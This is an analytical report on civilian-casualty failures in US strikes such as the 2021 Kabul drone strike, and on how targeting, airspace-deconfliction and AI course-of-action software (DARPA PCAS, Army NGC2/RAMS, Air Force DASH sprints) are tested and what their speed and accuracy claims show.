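According to KVIA, three people familiar with the events said that a warning about civilians, possibly including children in the car, came seconds before impact. Just Security's analyst, citing press reports, says the warning came from CIA analysts in a different location from the strike cell. The support teams that operated the drones could contact the cell only by secure text chat. A typed warning takes longer to notice than an abort call over the radio, especially for people watching video.

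The missile killed Ahmadi, three of his children, his cousin Naser and five younger children aged two to seven, according to CIVIC.

### The inspector general's recommendations

Said interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had been directly involved. His public findings, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), were that the participants had genuinely believed they were stopping an attack and that nobody had broken the law. He blamed confirmation bias, poor communication and errors in carrying out the strike. At his briefing he called the strike an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, as Roll Call reported in *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021).

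He recommended that the military introduce procedures to reduce confirmation bias, share information better during an operation, and review how it checks for civilians before a strike. One idea was "red-teaming", in which someone's job is to argue against the prevailing view. He limited his recommendations to urgent defensive strikes in cities, reasoning that forces usually have days to gather intelligence before other counterterrorism strikes.

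Extra days would probably have helped in this case, because the drones would have recorded Ahmadi going to the same office and carrying the same containers again. But longer observation doesn't by itself correct a mistaken interpretation. Airwars describes a strike in Raqqa, Syria, in December 2016 that killed at least seven civilians after the American-led coalition had observed the building for six hours. The observers wrongly thought the people there were carrying weapons and wearing tactical vests. Just Security's analyst argues that the Kabul cell used methods the military had developed over many years, so the same weaknesses probably affect strikes outside Said's narrow category.

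The military had already considered some of these remedies. In a record that The Intercept published as *Attachment 3-2*, an inquiry into an earlier strike in Somalia recommended telling analysts that accuracy mattered more than speed, and stressed that anyone in the operations room could speak up at any point. In Kabul, however, some of the people best placed to object were not in the room. The advice is sensible, but it works only if the person with doubts has seen the evidence and the commander is willing to wait.

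Said left discipline to the chain of command. In December 2021 the Pentagon said it would hold nobody accountable for the strike, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

### How the first damage assessments went wrong

On the day of the Kabul strike, a Central Command spokesman said the military was confident it had hit the right target. He said there were no indications of civilian casualties, and that significant secondary explosions showed the car had contained a substantial amount of explosives. About six hours after the strike, according to McKenzie, the command acknowledged that it might have killed civilians. On 1 September General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still called the strike "righteous".

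People inside the command had known about possible civilian deaths much sooner. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* quotes witness statements that Central Command later released. Six of nine witnesses learned soon after the strike that it might have killed civilians, one after about 20 minutes. Within three hours, analysts believed that three children were dead.

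The assessors misread the explosion in the same way that the cell had misread the water containers. They already believed that the car held explosives, so they took the large fireball as proof of that and as confirmation that it was the right car. Within days, civilian explosives experts told The New York Times and The Washington Post that the missile had caused the only significant explosion. They pointed to the blast pattern, the leaves still on nearby trees and the intact buildings around the site. The military had experts who could have looked for these signs, but nobody seems to have asked them whether the fireball had a more ordinary cause before the spokesman described it as evidence.

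McKenzie ordered an investigation within 24 hours, but the military had nobody on the ground near the strike, while The New York Times could collect security-camera footage of Ahmadi's day. The newspaper identified him a week before McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September. McKenzie said his investigators had used some of the newspaper's work. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, then ordered the review that he assigned to Said.

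Outsiders also forced the second review of Baghuz. Local sources were the first to report civilian deaths, according to Shiel's *The Failures of the Baghuz Strike Investigation*, but Austin ordered Garrett's review only after the newspaper's article, more than two and a half years later. Human Rights Watch (2022) reported that he also ordered a broader plan to reduce civilian harm, including a "center of excellence" on the subject.

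In May 2021, three months before the Kabul strike, the Department of Defense Inspector General reported that Central Command followed its procedures for choosing and attacking targets, but that its records of civilian casualties might contain errors and omissions. Without complete records, the Inspector General said, the command could not properly learn from earlier incidents. For example, a strike cell can't allow for the risk of mistaking water containers for explosives on video if nobody knows how often that has happened.

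Airwars had counted at least 8,198 civilian deaths from the coalition's campaign in Iraq and Syria by 2023, while the coalition had admitted to 1,437. Airwars often has to work from outside reports, so the difference doesn't prove that its figure is right, but many of the admitted cases began with a referral from Airwars. In one case from Ramadi, Iraq, in 2015, observers had seen a person dragging what they called "an unknown heavy object". After an allegation prompted a review, reviewers watched the same video on a 62-inch television and realised that the object was a child.

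### Would software have disagreed?

Software that marks every person in a video could have helped in Kabul, because it would have searched the whole courtyard while the cell concentrated on the car. It would have had about two minutes to detect the children through gaps in the trees. If it found nobody, it would have needed to show which parts of the courtyard the camera couldn't see, or it could have given the cell the same false confidence that the missing strobes gave the bomber crew in 2014. An alert would also have had to reach the person who could stop the launch by a faster route than text chat.

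A program that scored how suspicious the car was would probably have reached the same conclusion as the cell. If its designers had treated the first compound as an ISIS-K site, the car's score would have risen at 8:52. The program might then have rated the second compound and the man in the courtyard as suspicious because of their contact with the car. If analysts had supplied the training examples, it could also have learned to treat handovers of bags and careful loading as signs of a bomb. Its score would then repeat the cell's own interpretation, and a tired commander could easily mistake it for independent confirmation.

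A program that summarised the cell's messages would have a similar problem. Once somebody typed "explosives" instead of "containers", the summary would probably repeat the word. An analyst could ask a language model for innocent explanations, and the answers might well include water. They wouldn't show what the containers held, but they could prompt someone to check the building where the men had picked them up.

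The most useful programs would give the cell information that doesn't depend on what it already believes. One could check each stop against a record of charity offices, and might have identified the second compound seven hours before the strike. Just Security's analyst doubts that the military had a complete record of such places, or had put it into a system that the cell could use. Another program could count how many other white Corollas had stopped near the first compound that week, or how many drivers in Kabul were carrying containers. These counts would need wide video coverage and good data, but the cell could have seen from them how ordinary Ahmadi's day was. Korsak told Task & Purpose in 2026 that data quality and thorough validation are essential for autonomous systems, and they matter just as much for a program that only advises.

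At Baghuz, by contrast, the people watching the colour video needed advance warning of the attack and a direct way to reach the ground force commander before the F-15 dropped its bombs. Software that detected women and children would have added nothing, because, according to Philipps, they had already recognised the crowd.

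## Software that sends the request and clears the airspace

At Baghuz, information did not reach the person who needed it in time. Developers have been working on that problem for longer than on any other part of the procedure. In the United States, they began with the conversation between the controller and the aircrew. More recently they have worked on clearance of fires, which the US Army claims to have cut from over 45 minutes to under 5.

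### Six minutes from a tablet

In July 2010 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called Persistent Close Air Support. *PCAS*, the agency's summary of the programme, describes a method that had changed little since the First World War. A controller and a pilot worked by voice, at best with a common paper map, and could take up to an hour to confer, get into position and strike. DARPA wanted to cut that to six minutes.

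The controller would have a tablet that showed a map and sent the target's location to a computer on the aircraft. That computer would recommend a route and a weapon. The controller and the crew would then choose the weapon together, and both would have to authorise its release. The US Air Force has also run experiments in matching weapons to targets.

DARPA first tested the whole system on 27 March 2015, during a Marine Corps exercise in the American south-west. According to DARPA's *Marine Corps Leadership “Very Pleased” with 1st Successful Demonstration* (2015), a controller marked a position near an unmanned truck on his tablet and sent it to an Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. The weapons officer on board also had a tablet, so the two had the same information when they confirmed the shot. A missile carrying no explosive hit the chosen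 spot just over four minutes after the controller started. From April to June, A-10 attack aircraft flew 50 sorties with the system in Nevada. Ten of these included live weapons, and all ten met the six-minute goal. DARPA's *PCAS Prototype Completes Successful Tests on A-10 Thunderbolt II Fighter* (2015) adds that a controller could command a strike with as few as three clicks.

These are good results for the part of the procedure that DARPA timed. It timed the Marine test from when the controller began until the missile hit. DARPA mentions no headquarters, no-strike check or collateral damage estimate in its account of either test. It also used two different baselines. It called the Marine test more than seven times faster than the old method, which it now said could take "half hour or more". Against the hour in its programme summary, the same test would have been about 14 times faster.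 DARPA doesn't report having timed a crew using voice and paper on the same task.

In the orchard example, 20 minutes passed between the request and the release of the weapon. The jets took five minutes to arrive, and the aborted run and the low pass took another five. The brief and readback, the steps a tablet would shorten most, took three.

### What the services kept

DARPA sent at least 500 of the tablets to units in Afghanistan between December 2012 and March 2013, long before the tests ended, and they replaced paper maps there. According to the Office of the Naval Inspector General's *Alleged Vulnerabilities of the Kinetic Integrated Low-Cost Software Integrated Tactical Combat Handheld* (2018), two versions of the software grew out of the programme. A Navy weapons centre developed KILSWITCH, which Marines used in Afghanistan and Iraq. An Air Force laboratory developed the Android Tactical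 Assault Kit, which thousands of people across the services had by September 2015.

The Marine Corps then made the tablet part of its standard equipment. The U.S. Army's *AMRDEC technology increases USMC fire support readiness* describes how engineers merged KILSWITCH, which handled air support and maps, with an Army program that handled messages to artillery. The Marines fielded the result, the Target Handoff System version 2, in fiscal year 2018. Gonzales (2019) reports in *Handheld digital targeting system provides fire and air support to Marines* that a Marine can use it to request aircraft, artillery, mortars or naval gunfire from one device. An analyst for the system told him that it reduces human error because nobody has to pass targeting information by voice.

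That is true of errors in speaking, hearing and copying, but not of a wrong position transmitted accurately, as happened near Kandahar in 2001. The battalion and brigade consent to a radio request by staying silent, but they may never see a digital request sent from one tablet to one headquarters. The designers therefore have to make the software send them a copy and give them a way to object.

The tablets also spread faster than anyone could check them, and an app that soldiers like can become part of how they call for air support before anyone responsible for its security has approved it. A whistleblower complained that KILSWITCH and a near-identical app, APASS, had serious security flaws, and a Navy investigation upheld the complaint. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Apps Used in Combat by U.S. Troops Were Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks* (2018) reported that the Navy's developers had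 given units inaccurate and incomplete information while urging them to adopt the software. Some users had installed it on tablets and phones they had bought themselves. The Naval Inspector General accepted that authorised devices could contain the flaws, and found that the Marine Corps was using KILSWITCH on an authorised device.

### From one strike to a whole division's airspace

The Target Handoff System connects an observer with a weapon. It does not solve the larger problem of coordinating a division's guns, helicopters, drones and jets, which may all use the same airspace. DARPA also worked on that problem. In a simulated battle in late 2022, its ASTARTE software planned flight paths that kept missiles, artillery fire, and crewed and uncrewed aircraft apart, according to ASDNews' *DARPA, Services Demo Battlefield Airspace Deconfliction Software* (2023).

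The US Army's current effort is part of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which is meant to replace older systems that each handled one job, such as artillery, supply or airspace. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes NGC2 as four layers: radios and satellites move the data, computers store it, a common data layer makes it available to everyone, and applications let people use it. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, in an interface built around software from the defence company Anduril.

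Clearance of fires depends mostly on shared data. While the artillery and airspace staffs work on separate systems, a person has to transfer each planned shot from one system to the other and check it against the airspace plan. A program can do this check once both sets of plans are in the same place.

The software took longer to develop than the Army's first demonstrations might suggest. In November 2025 the 4th Infantry Division, which was testing the prototype, fired its guns on a range where it controlled the airspace itself. Joseph Welch, the official leading the effort, told reporters that existing tools could not separate aircraft and artillery fast enough now that there were so many drones. He said in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025) that he had just seen a demonstration of new airspace applications, but that they did not yet connect to the new artillery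 software. At the same briefing an artillery commander predicted that a software release due at the end of the month would let his guns fire every kind of mission they needed. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in December the software still could not handle some of these missions, although the division met 11 of its 13 critical objectives. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said that the missing code had not been due until January.

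By July 2026 the division had a set of airspace applications from several companies, which it called the Realtime Airspace Management Suite (RAMS). It took the suite to Project Convergence, a ten-day exercise in the Mojave Desert with about 10,000 soldiers and a live opposing force.

### How a program finds a conflict

According to Ballew's *When Seconds Count* (2026), RAMS shows airspace restrictions, planned artillery fire, units' reported positions and intended movements, flight corridors and timings on a single screen. Ballew calls its analysis "physics-based" but doesn't explain the method.

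A program can represent each activity as a region of space with a start and an end time. The path of a shell is a thin curved tube, which the program widens to allow for wind and variation between shots. A flight corridor is a long box with a floor, a ceiling and hours of use. A patrol is a circle on the ground around its last reported position. The program checks each pair of activities for overlap in space and then in time, and treats them as conflicting only if they overlap in both.

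With *n* activities there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to check. Twenty activities make 190 pairs and 60 make 1,770, so tripling the traffic means about nine times as many comparisons. This is why drones have made the job so much harder for people with maps and telephones, and why it suits a computer.

Suppose a battery plans to fire from 14:10:00 to 14:12:00. A helicopter carrying a casualty is due to pass in front of the guns, where the shells will still be climbing through its height, and it will be in their path from 14:11:00 to 14:11:40. The staff want a margin of 30 seconds on each side, so no shell may cross the helicopter's route between 14:10:30 and 14:12:10, which conflicts with the battery's plan. If the guns wait, they start at 14:12:10, which is 2 minutes 10 seconds late. If the helicopter waits, it can enter the shells' path at 14:12:30, which is 90 seconds late. Either delay removes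 the conflict without changing anyone's route or height.

The program can calculate that the second delay is 40 seconds shorter, but the shorter delay isn't necessarily the better choice. The casualty may be bleeding badly, or the guns may be supporting a platoon that is about to be overrun. The staff could decide in advance that casualty flights always go first, but the program would then apply that rule even when the platoon could not wait.

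Soldiers on the ground are harder to represent than shells because nobody has planned their movements to the second. In the orchard example, the display showed a reconnaissance section 900 metres from the target, but the position was 35 minutes old. A program that treats the marker as the section's current position will report no conflict. A more careful program assumes that the soldiers may have been walking at 4 kilometres an hour since then, so it draws a circle with a radius of about 2.3 kilometres around the marker and reports a possible conflict because the orchard is inside it. The careful program is right to do this, but when radio links are bad it will report many possible conflicts, and somebody has to call the units to resolve them.

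DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) reports that soldiers at Project Convergence found the live tracking of friendly positions useful, but said that equipment lost its connection fairly often and some applications did not show all the data they needed. Hardware overheated, and a few soldiers kept antennas working by covering them with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Axios reported that others were still learning to use their tablets and kept maps on whiteboards as a backup. When a connection is lost, the last known position stays on the screen and looks current unless the display also shows its age.

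Some units will not appear on the screen for years. The Army's tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but GAO found that it had no detailed schedule and no estimate of the total cost. Equipping the 4th Infantry Division alone cost over $1 billion. The Army announced that I Corps headquarters would be next (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). By September, III Armored Corps was receiving a basic version (Lawrence, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026). The commander in charge of fielding has since said that the timing depends on resources (Ceder, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, 2026). Welch expects it to be easier to supply data and applications to higher headquarters than radios and small computers to units lower down. A headquarters could therefore have a program that clears fires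 before all its soldiers have devices to report where they are, and the program would treat ground occupied by an unequipped platoon as empty.

### The claims about speed

Ballew reports that staff at the division's joint air-ground integration center used RAMS to cut the time needed to separate aircraft and artillery fire from more than 45 minutes, "for a well-trained cell", to under 5. Seven months earlier, Major Walt Ange, who ran the center, had told The Washington Times, "We've gone from minutes to, right now, seconds." The newspaper wrote, without quoting him, that the process had previously taken up to 20 minutes.

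| Source | Old time | New time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, programme goal | Up to 60 minutes | 6 minutes | From calling in a strike to impact |
| DARPA, Marine test of March 2015 | Half an hour or more | Just over 4 minutes | From the controller's first action to impact |
| The Washington Times, December 2025 | Up to 20 minutes | "Seconds" | Deciding on a strike, including checks on airspace, troops and the weapon |
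| Ballew, July 2026 | Over 45 minutes | Under 5 minutes | Separating aircraft and artillery fire |

The two Army claims come from the same division but conflict, because one part of the decision can't have taken more than 45 minutes if the whole decision took 20 at most. They most likely describe different tasks. In December the division was shooting on its home ranges, while in July it faced an opponent and had far more aircraft and troops to keep apart. The new time was also longer in July, minutes rather than seconds, which suggests a harder problem. Combining the two claims into a fall from 45 minutes to a few seconds would be misleading.

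The Army also measured its own performance. In his article on the Army's website, Ballew doesn't say how many clearances the staff timed, how much the times varied, or whether anybody measured the 45 minutes at the exercise or remembered it from earlier ones. Anduril has described something closer to a controlled comparison, in which crews with its artillery software fired 26 live missions beside crews with the old equipment. The company wrote that the crews with the old equipment struggled with delays while the others were "firing digitally in seconds". But this is a seller's account, and it concerns gunnery, not airspace. The Army Test and Evaluation Command, which is part of the Army but a better judge than the unit or the vendor, also writes detailed reports on the trials. According to GAO, the Command found that the communications links worked well at an exercise in early 2026 but had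 not been "stressed to the fullest capacity".

Neither Ballew nor The Washington Times gives an error rate. A program of this kind can miss a real conflict, which may let a shell hit a helicopter, or report a conflict that does not exist, which delays support for no reason. If the designers make the tubes around the shells thinner and the circles around the patrols smaller, the program will report fewer false conflicts and the staff will clear missions faster, but they will miss more real conflicts. A clearance time therefore means little without the number of conflicts missed. The Army could measure that number cheaply by giving the same 200 practice requests, some with hidden conflicts, to a staff with the old tools and a staff with the new ones, then counting the conflicts each staff missed.

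Faster clearance lets the aircraft attack much sooner only when clearance is the slowest job. In the orchard example, the staff ran several checks in parallel. If the clearance had taken one minute instead of seven, the first run would still have started at about the same time, because the identification and the revised estimate were not ready before minute 12. If the clearance had taken 45 minutes, it would have held up everything else.

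Ukraine has used related software in war. Its best-known program, GIS Arta, takes a target reported by an observer or a drone and proposes which of the guns within range should fire. Press reports in 2022 credited it with cutting the time from about 20 minutes to one. Journalists have often compared it with an app that sends the nearest taxi, and the comparison supports the American idea that distributing a mission is largely a matter of looking up who is near, loaded and free. It is weaker evidence about clearing airspace, because choosing a gun is a different problem from keeping its shells away from a division's own helicopters. Army officials told GAO that C2 Fix, a quicker package of radios and software that preceded NGC2, was their first response to what they had learned from the war.

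### Who could open the system, and who would know

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, signed an internal memo warning that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need, and that the system did not log what they did. "We cannot see what users are doing," he wrote, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the system as very high risk because an enemy could probably get in and stay there undetected. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* reports that he also complained of a rush to add capabilities without proper oversight.

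The Army had not assessed the security of some of the outside applications. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others had more than 200 each that still needed assessment. The second figure may overstate the problem, because automatic scans find only potential flaws and engineers often dismiss them after a closer look, as the Naval Inspector General's investigators explained in the KILSWITCH case. The lack of access control and logging was a more basic problem, and a definite one.

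The Army replied that the process had worked. Leonel Garciga, its chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo had helped it to sort and reduce the risks. Collins (2025) reported that the Army had identified and resolved the problems, which were in an earlier version. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir, another of the contractors, said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. It is reasonable for a security review to find faults in a prototype a few weeks into testing, and better to find them before a war. But the replies quoted by BNN Bloomberg don't explain what the system now records or who can change what.

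By August 2026, Army officials were telling Axios that every application went through code scans and a risk assessment before soldiers used it. In one test, monitoring software detected odd behaviour in an application and automatically isolated it while people investigated. That is a sensible precaution, but it also means software acted without a person's decision. If it isolates the airspace application during a fight, staff need to know at once that their screen has stopped updating and need another way to clear a mission.

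Access control matters to approval because engagement authority belongs to a particular person. If anyone with a tablet can mark an area as clear, move a unit's marker or extend a flight corridor's hours, a battalion commander who sees the word "clear" can't be sure that his fire-support officer entered it. On the radio, he would at least recognise the officer's voice.

Logs are also needed so that people can find out afterwards who approved a strike and what they knew. In the orchard example, a record of who had opened the request would have helped an investigator distinguish the liaison officer who had no objection from the one who had left the radio. After Baghuz, a record of what was open on the commander's screen would have settled whether he had the high-definition video. The same records could supply the missing error rate by showing how often staff overruled the program and how often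 a conflict turned up after it had reported none.

To be useful for these purposes, an entry would have to record not only a name and a time but also the positions on the screen, how old they were, the program's recommendation, and what the person did with it. Even then, like the approvals recorded at Kunduz, it would not prove that anyone had thought about the decision. A long series of entries reveals more. If an officer accepted 300 clearances in a row, each within two seconds, his supervisor could fairly conclude that he was not checking them.

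Logging also depends on how people use the equipment. Ellis told Axios that an early version of the tablet made soldiers repeatedly enter long passwords, in combat gloves and in moving vehicles. His commanders got the vendors to change it so that a soldier logs in once. This was the right change, because soldiers who can't get into a system during a firefight will stop using it or share a password. But when several people in a vehicle use the same tablet, the log may record everything they do under the name of whoever logged in that morning.

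### The approval that stayed with people

RAMS compares shell paths, flight corridors and reported positions to find conflicts. People used to do this on maps and by telephone, and there is no good reason for them to continue if the program misses no more conflicts than they do. The Army needs the program mainly because of drones, but Ballew describes their full inclusion as still planned.

His list of what the program compares does not include protected places. Clearance of fires normally includes checking for them, but a program with only those inputs can report "clear" for a strike on a school as long as no friendly aircraft, shells or soldiers are in the way. At Kunduz, it would not have flagged the hospital. Staff who see "clear" on a screen need to know which checks it covers.

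Ballew also doesn't say who makes the final decision on a clearance. The center's staff operate the program, but they may not have to accept each result before the guns fire. If they don't, the program grants clearance automatically instead of only recommending it.

In their published descriptions, both programmes leave people to make the decisions before and after the calculation. Somebody still has to identify the target, a commander still has to approve the attack, and in DARPA's design both the controller and the crew had to authorise the weapon. But these people lose some of the contact with others that the slow method required. Ballew counts it as a gain that fewer staff have to coordinate by hand, and mostly it is. However, a fire-support officer who telephones a unit about a flight corridor may also learn that one of its sections has moved. If the software does the comparison, he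 will make that call only when it flags a position as too old to trust.

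## US Air Force experiments in matching weapons to targets

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has been testing software that proposes plans, whereas the Army's airspace software checks plans that people have already made. The tests take place in two-week events called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The most striking results came from the autumn 2025 sprint, where programs produced courses of action in under a minute and 97 per cent of the best program's plans were workable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were workable. There is little reason to doubt that the software is faster, but the evidence about quality is more limited. None of the published accounts gives a figure for how often an officer spotted a bad plan before choosing it.

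### Who took part and what they compared

Most of the military participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft in flight from a control room or a radar aircraft. A squadron from Nellis Air Force Base hosts them at an unclassified site in Las Vegas so that software companies and allies can take part. The team in charge has divided the work of commanding a battle into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Each of the 2025 sprints tested software for one of these decisions.

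In an Air Force experiment in April 2025, American and Canadian staff had to decide which actions were possible, permissible and desirable towards something on the battlefield, such as attacking or resupplying it. They went through one combat scenario without AI software, then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that they decided seven times as fast with the software and produced three times as many valid solutions, and that the software made about as many errors as people. Because everyone used the software second, some of the improvement may have come from practice. The organisers could have separated the effect of practice from that of the software by giving half the crews the software first.

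The July 2025 sprint focused on a decision called "match effectors", choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Six company teams and one military team competed, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The developers watched crews work unaided, wrote their programs, and tested them in 45-minute simulations while battle managers pointed out problems. The organisers then compared crews working alone with crews using the software.

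The simulated battle differed greatly from close air support. DefenseScoop's reporter, who watched part of the event, describes a generic war in which aircraft cross to the enemy's side to bomb targets or shoot down aircraft. The crews could also call on Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber attacks. A platoon under fire usually has far fewer options. In the orchard example, the air operations staff took two minutes to pick a pair of jets, and identifying the people under the trees took longer.

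The task also began after somebody had identified the target. A program that matches weapons to targets could have recommended a workable attack on the hospital at Kunduz, because the crew would have listed the hospital as an enemy-held compound.

### Eight seconds and ten options

The officials who described the July 2025 sprint gave inconsistent figures. Colonel John Ohlund leads the team that runs the sprints, and Major General Robert Claude represents the Space Force on that team. Claude's account comes from The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Besner Carranza was an airman in one of the crews.

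| Who | People alone | Software | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohlund and the Department of War | No figure | Under 10 seconds | 16 times as fast, 30 times as many options |
| Claude | 3 options in 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | 120 times as fast, about 3 times as many options (calculated from his figures) |
| Carranza | About 10 minutes | "Much faster", in DefenseScoop's words | No figure |

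Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gave a fourth figure, 400 times as fast, by comparing the rates at which Claude and the people produced options. Claude produced 1.25 options a second and the people one every 5.3 minutes. Ohlund's much smaller figure would make sense if he had counted the time people spent working with the results, since a sixteenth of 16 minutes is one minute. This is only a guess, because he described his figure as the speed of the machines' recommendations.

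Time spent checking would change all of these comparisons. If a battle manager needs a minute to check each option, the job takes 10 minutes and 8 seconds for ten options, about 1.6 times as fast as the old method. If he checks only the first three, it takes 3 minutes and 8 seconds, about five times as fast, but he has let the program choose which three he looks at.

Officials also described the quality of the options differently. The Department of War called the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". A few days later Claude told reporters that the options "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example was a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, when cloud can block its sensor. Both descriptions could be accurate, because people also propose attacks that would not work. The Department of War doesn't give the human error rate, so its comparison doesn't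 show how accurate the software was. It does say that about 70 per cent of one program's recommendations were valid, and it estimates that correcting a single algorithm, which nobody had yet done, would have raised this above 90 per cent.

A program that makes mistakes at the same rate as people but produces 30 times as many options also produces 30 times as many bad ones. If 70 per cent of options are valid, a list of three contains about one bad option and a list of 300 contains about 90.

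Breaking Defense points out that subtle mistakes like the ones Claude described are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. The infrared weapon is a sensible choice on a clear day, so the plan looks fine to anyone who forgets about the cloud. A rule about cloud and a current weather report should easily prevent this mistake, and Claude blamed the two-week schedule for the missing checks. Mistakes that nobody on the development team has thought of are harder to prevent.

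People are also least able to check the options they most need the software to suggest. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he first thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft he knows well, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. He wanted software to suggest options he would otherwise miss. He also said he wasn't trained to make full use of the other services' systems, so he might not notice if a program had misunderstood what the satellite could see.

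Major General Luke Cropsey, who managed the Air Force's purchases of command software, proposed limiting each use of AI to a narrow task. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argues that people can then tell roughly what the answer should look like and question it when it looks wrong. A reviewer who knew the weapon and the weather would then have caught the infrared weapon. Narrow tasks would also rule out many of the unfamiliar combinations that Mucheberger found useful. The Air Force could instead have a specialist in each system check the options that use it, though this would be slower.

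### What the 97 per cent and 48 per cent compare

In September 2025 the programs had to produce whole courses of action, including routes, timing, fuel and supporting aircraft. American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The problems set included planning an air strike, moving aircraft whose home base had been damaged, and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official account by an Air Force public affairs writer, reports under a minute against about 19 minutes, and 97 per cent against 48 per cent.

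The 97 per cent is the score of the best of the seven teams' programs, while the 48 per cent is for people in general. Henley gives no figure for the other six programs or for the best crew. The highest of several scores also tends to reflect luck. Suppose seven programs each produce workable plans 70 per cent of the time, and the judges score 20 plans from each. The highest score will be about 83 per cent on average, even though the programs are equally good. Luck of that size can't explain a score of 97 per cent, so the winning program was probably good at these problems. But a headquarters that bought one of the seven without knowing which had won would have no reason to expect 97 per cent.

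Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the winning company had also put all the data into a standard form, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its program. The minute does not include this work. In a war, staff could do much of it in advance for facts that change slowly, such as an aircraft's range, but not for a message that arrives during the attack in an unexpected format.

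The exercise was harder for the human crews than their usual jobs. Both the crews and the software teams received about 20 pages of briefing documents and tables beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered the details under pressure. The organisers deliberately put the crews under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also worked with unclassified substitutes for the systems and data they knew.

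The 48 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how an experienced crew performs in its own control room, though it may be a fair one for a crew in an unfamiliar crisis. The troops at Kunduz had been fighting for almost four days, and staff in a large war would often have to plan with aircraft and ships they had never used. If half the staff's plans were unworkable, a program that stored every table would be a great help, even if well below 97 per cent of its own plans were workable.

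Weather was missing from much of the test because the simulation could not fully include it. People supplied its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund told Henley that weather was not a primary focus, but Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron, called it a key focus in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. Either way, telling a program that an airfield has closed does not test whether it can use a forecast to rule out a weapon that cannot see through cloud. The September result therefore gives little reassurance about the one July mistake that Claude described in detail.

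The Air Force also judged its own experiment. Henley doesn't say who decided which plans were viable, what standard they applied, or whether they knew which plans came from software. Ohlund's team had built the model of 52 decisions that the programs followed, and was testing whether it worked. The judges may have been careful, but the team could easily have removed the doubt by putting all the plans in the same format, hiding where each came from, and having outside officers score them. Ohlund said his team saw no "hallucinations", meaning invented or irrelevant answers, but a plan can use only real aircraft and still be unworkable.

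The speed figures are less open to dispute, though they too are loose. Ohlund said the software was "up to 90%" faster, but cutting 19 minutes to under one minute saves nearly 95 per cent. Either saving is large, but Ohlund told Breaking Defense that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in making a plan that forces can carry out, and that none of the tools was ready for use. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began the sprint as a sceptic, described some of the results as "80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on, so a crew that has to complete them will need more than a minute.

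### What the Air Force published in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined three decisions in one experiment. One program recommended possible actions for a target, another ranked the aircraft or weapons for each action, and a third added the support they would need. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) explains that each simulation used programs from three teams, linked by software from the Air Force Research Laboratory.

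Mistakes can accumulate along such a chain. If each program is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three are right only 73 per cent of the time. A good option that the first program leaves out will be missing from the later programs' output. For example, if the first program recommends only attacks, the other two will rank and support attacks, and nobody will see a plan to keep watching.

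The published evidence for the combined tools is mostly one captain's experience. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley reports that Capt. Adam Sochia called the options accurate and said his team could now finish five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour it had needed for one a week earlier. Sochia had also had a week of practice, and the developers had spent that week changing the software to suit teams like his. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data were still being analyzed and early trends resembled the previous results.

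The latest sprint, in July 2026, aimed to automate recommendations about targets and generate courses of action quickly, according to the caption of an official photograph, Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. A member of the Space Force led the crew. The rules of engagement changed while the simulation was running, which is a valuable addition because a plan that was permissible at 14:00 may need a more senior commander's approval at 14:10, or may be prohibited altogether. A list made at 14:00 won't show this unless the program checks it again.

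Software at the July event measured how crews worked with and without the companies' tools, and showed the measurements to crews and developers after each trial. This should help developers improve their programs quickly. It could also lead them to tune the programs to that scenario and those measurements, so a fair final test would need a scenario the developers had never seen.

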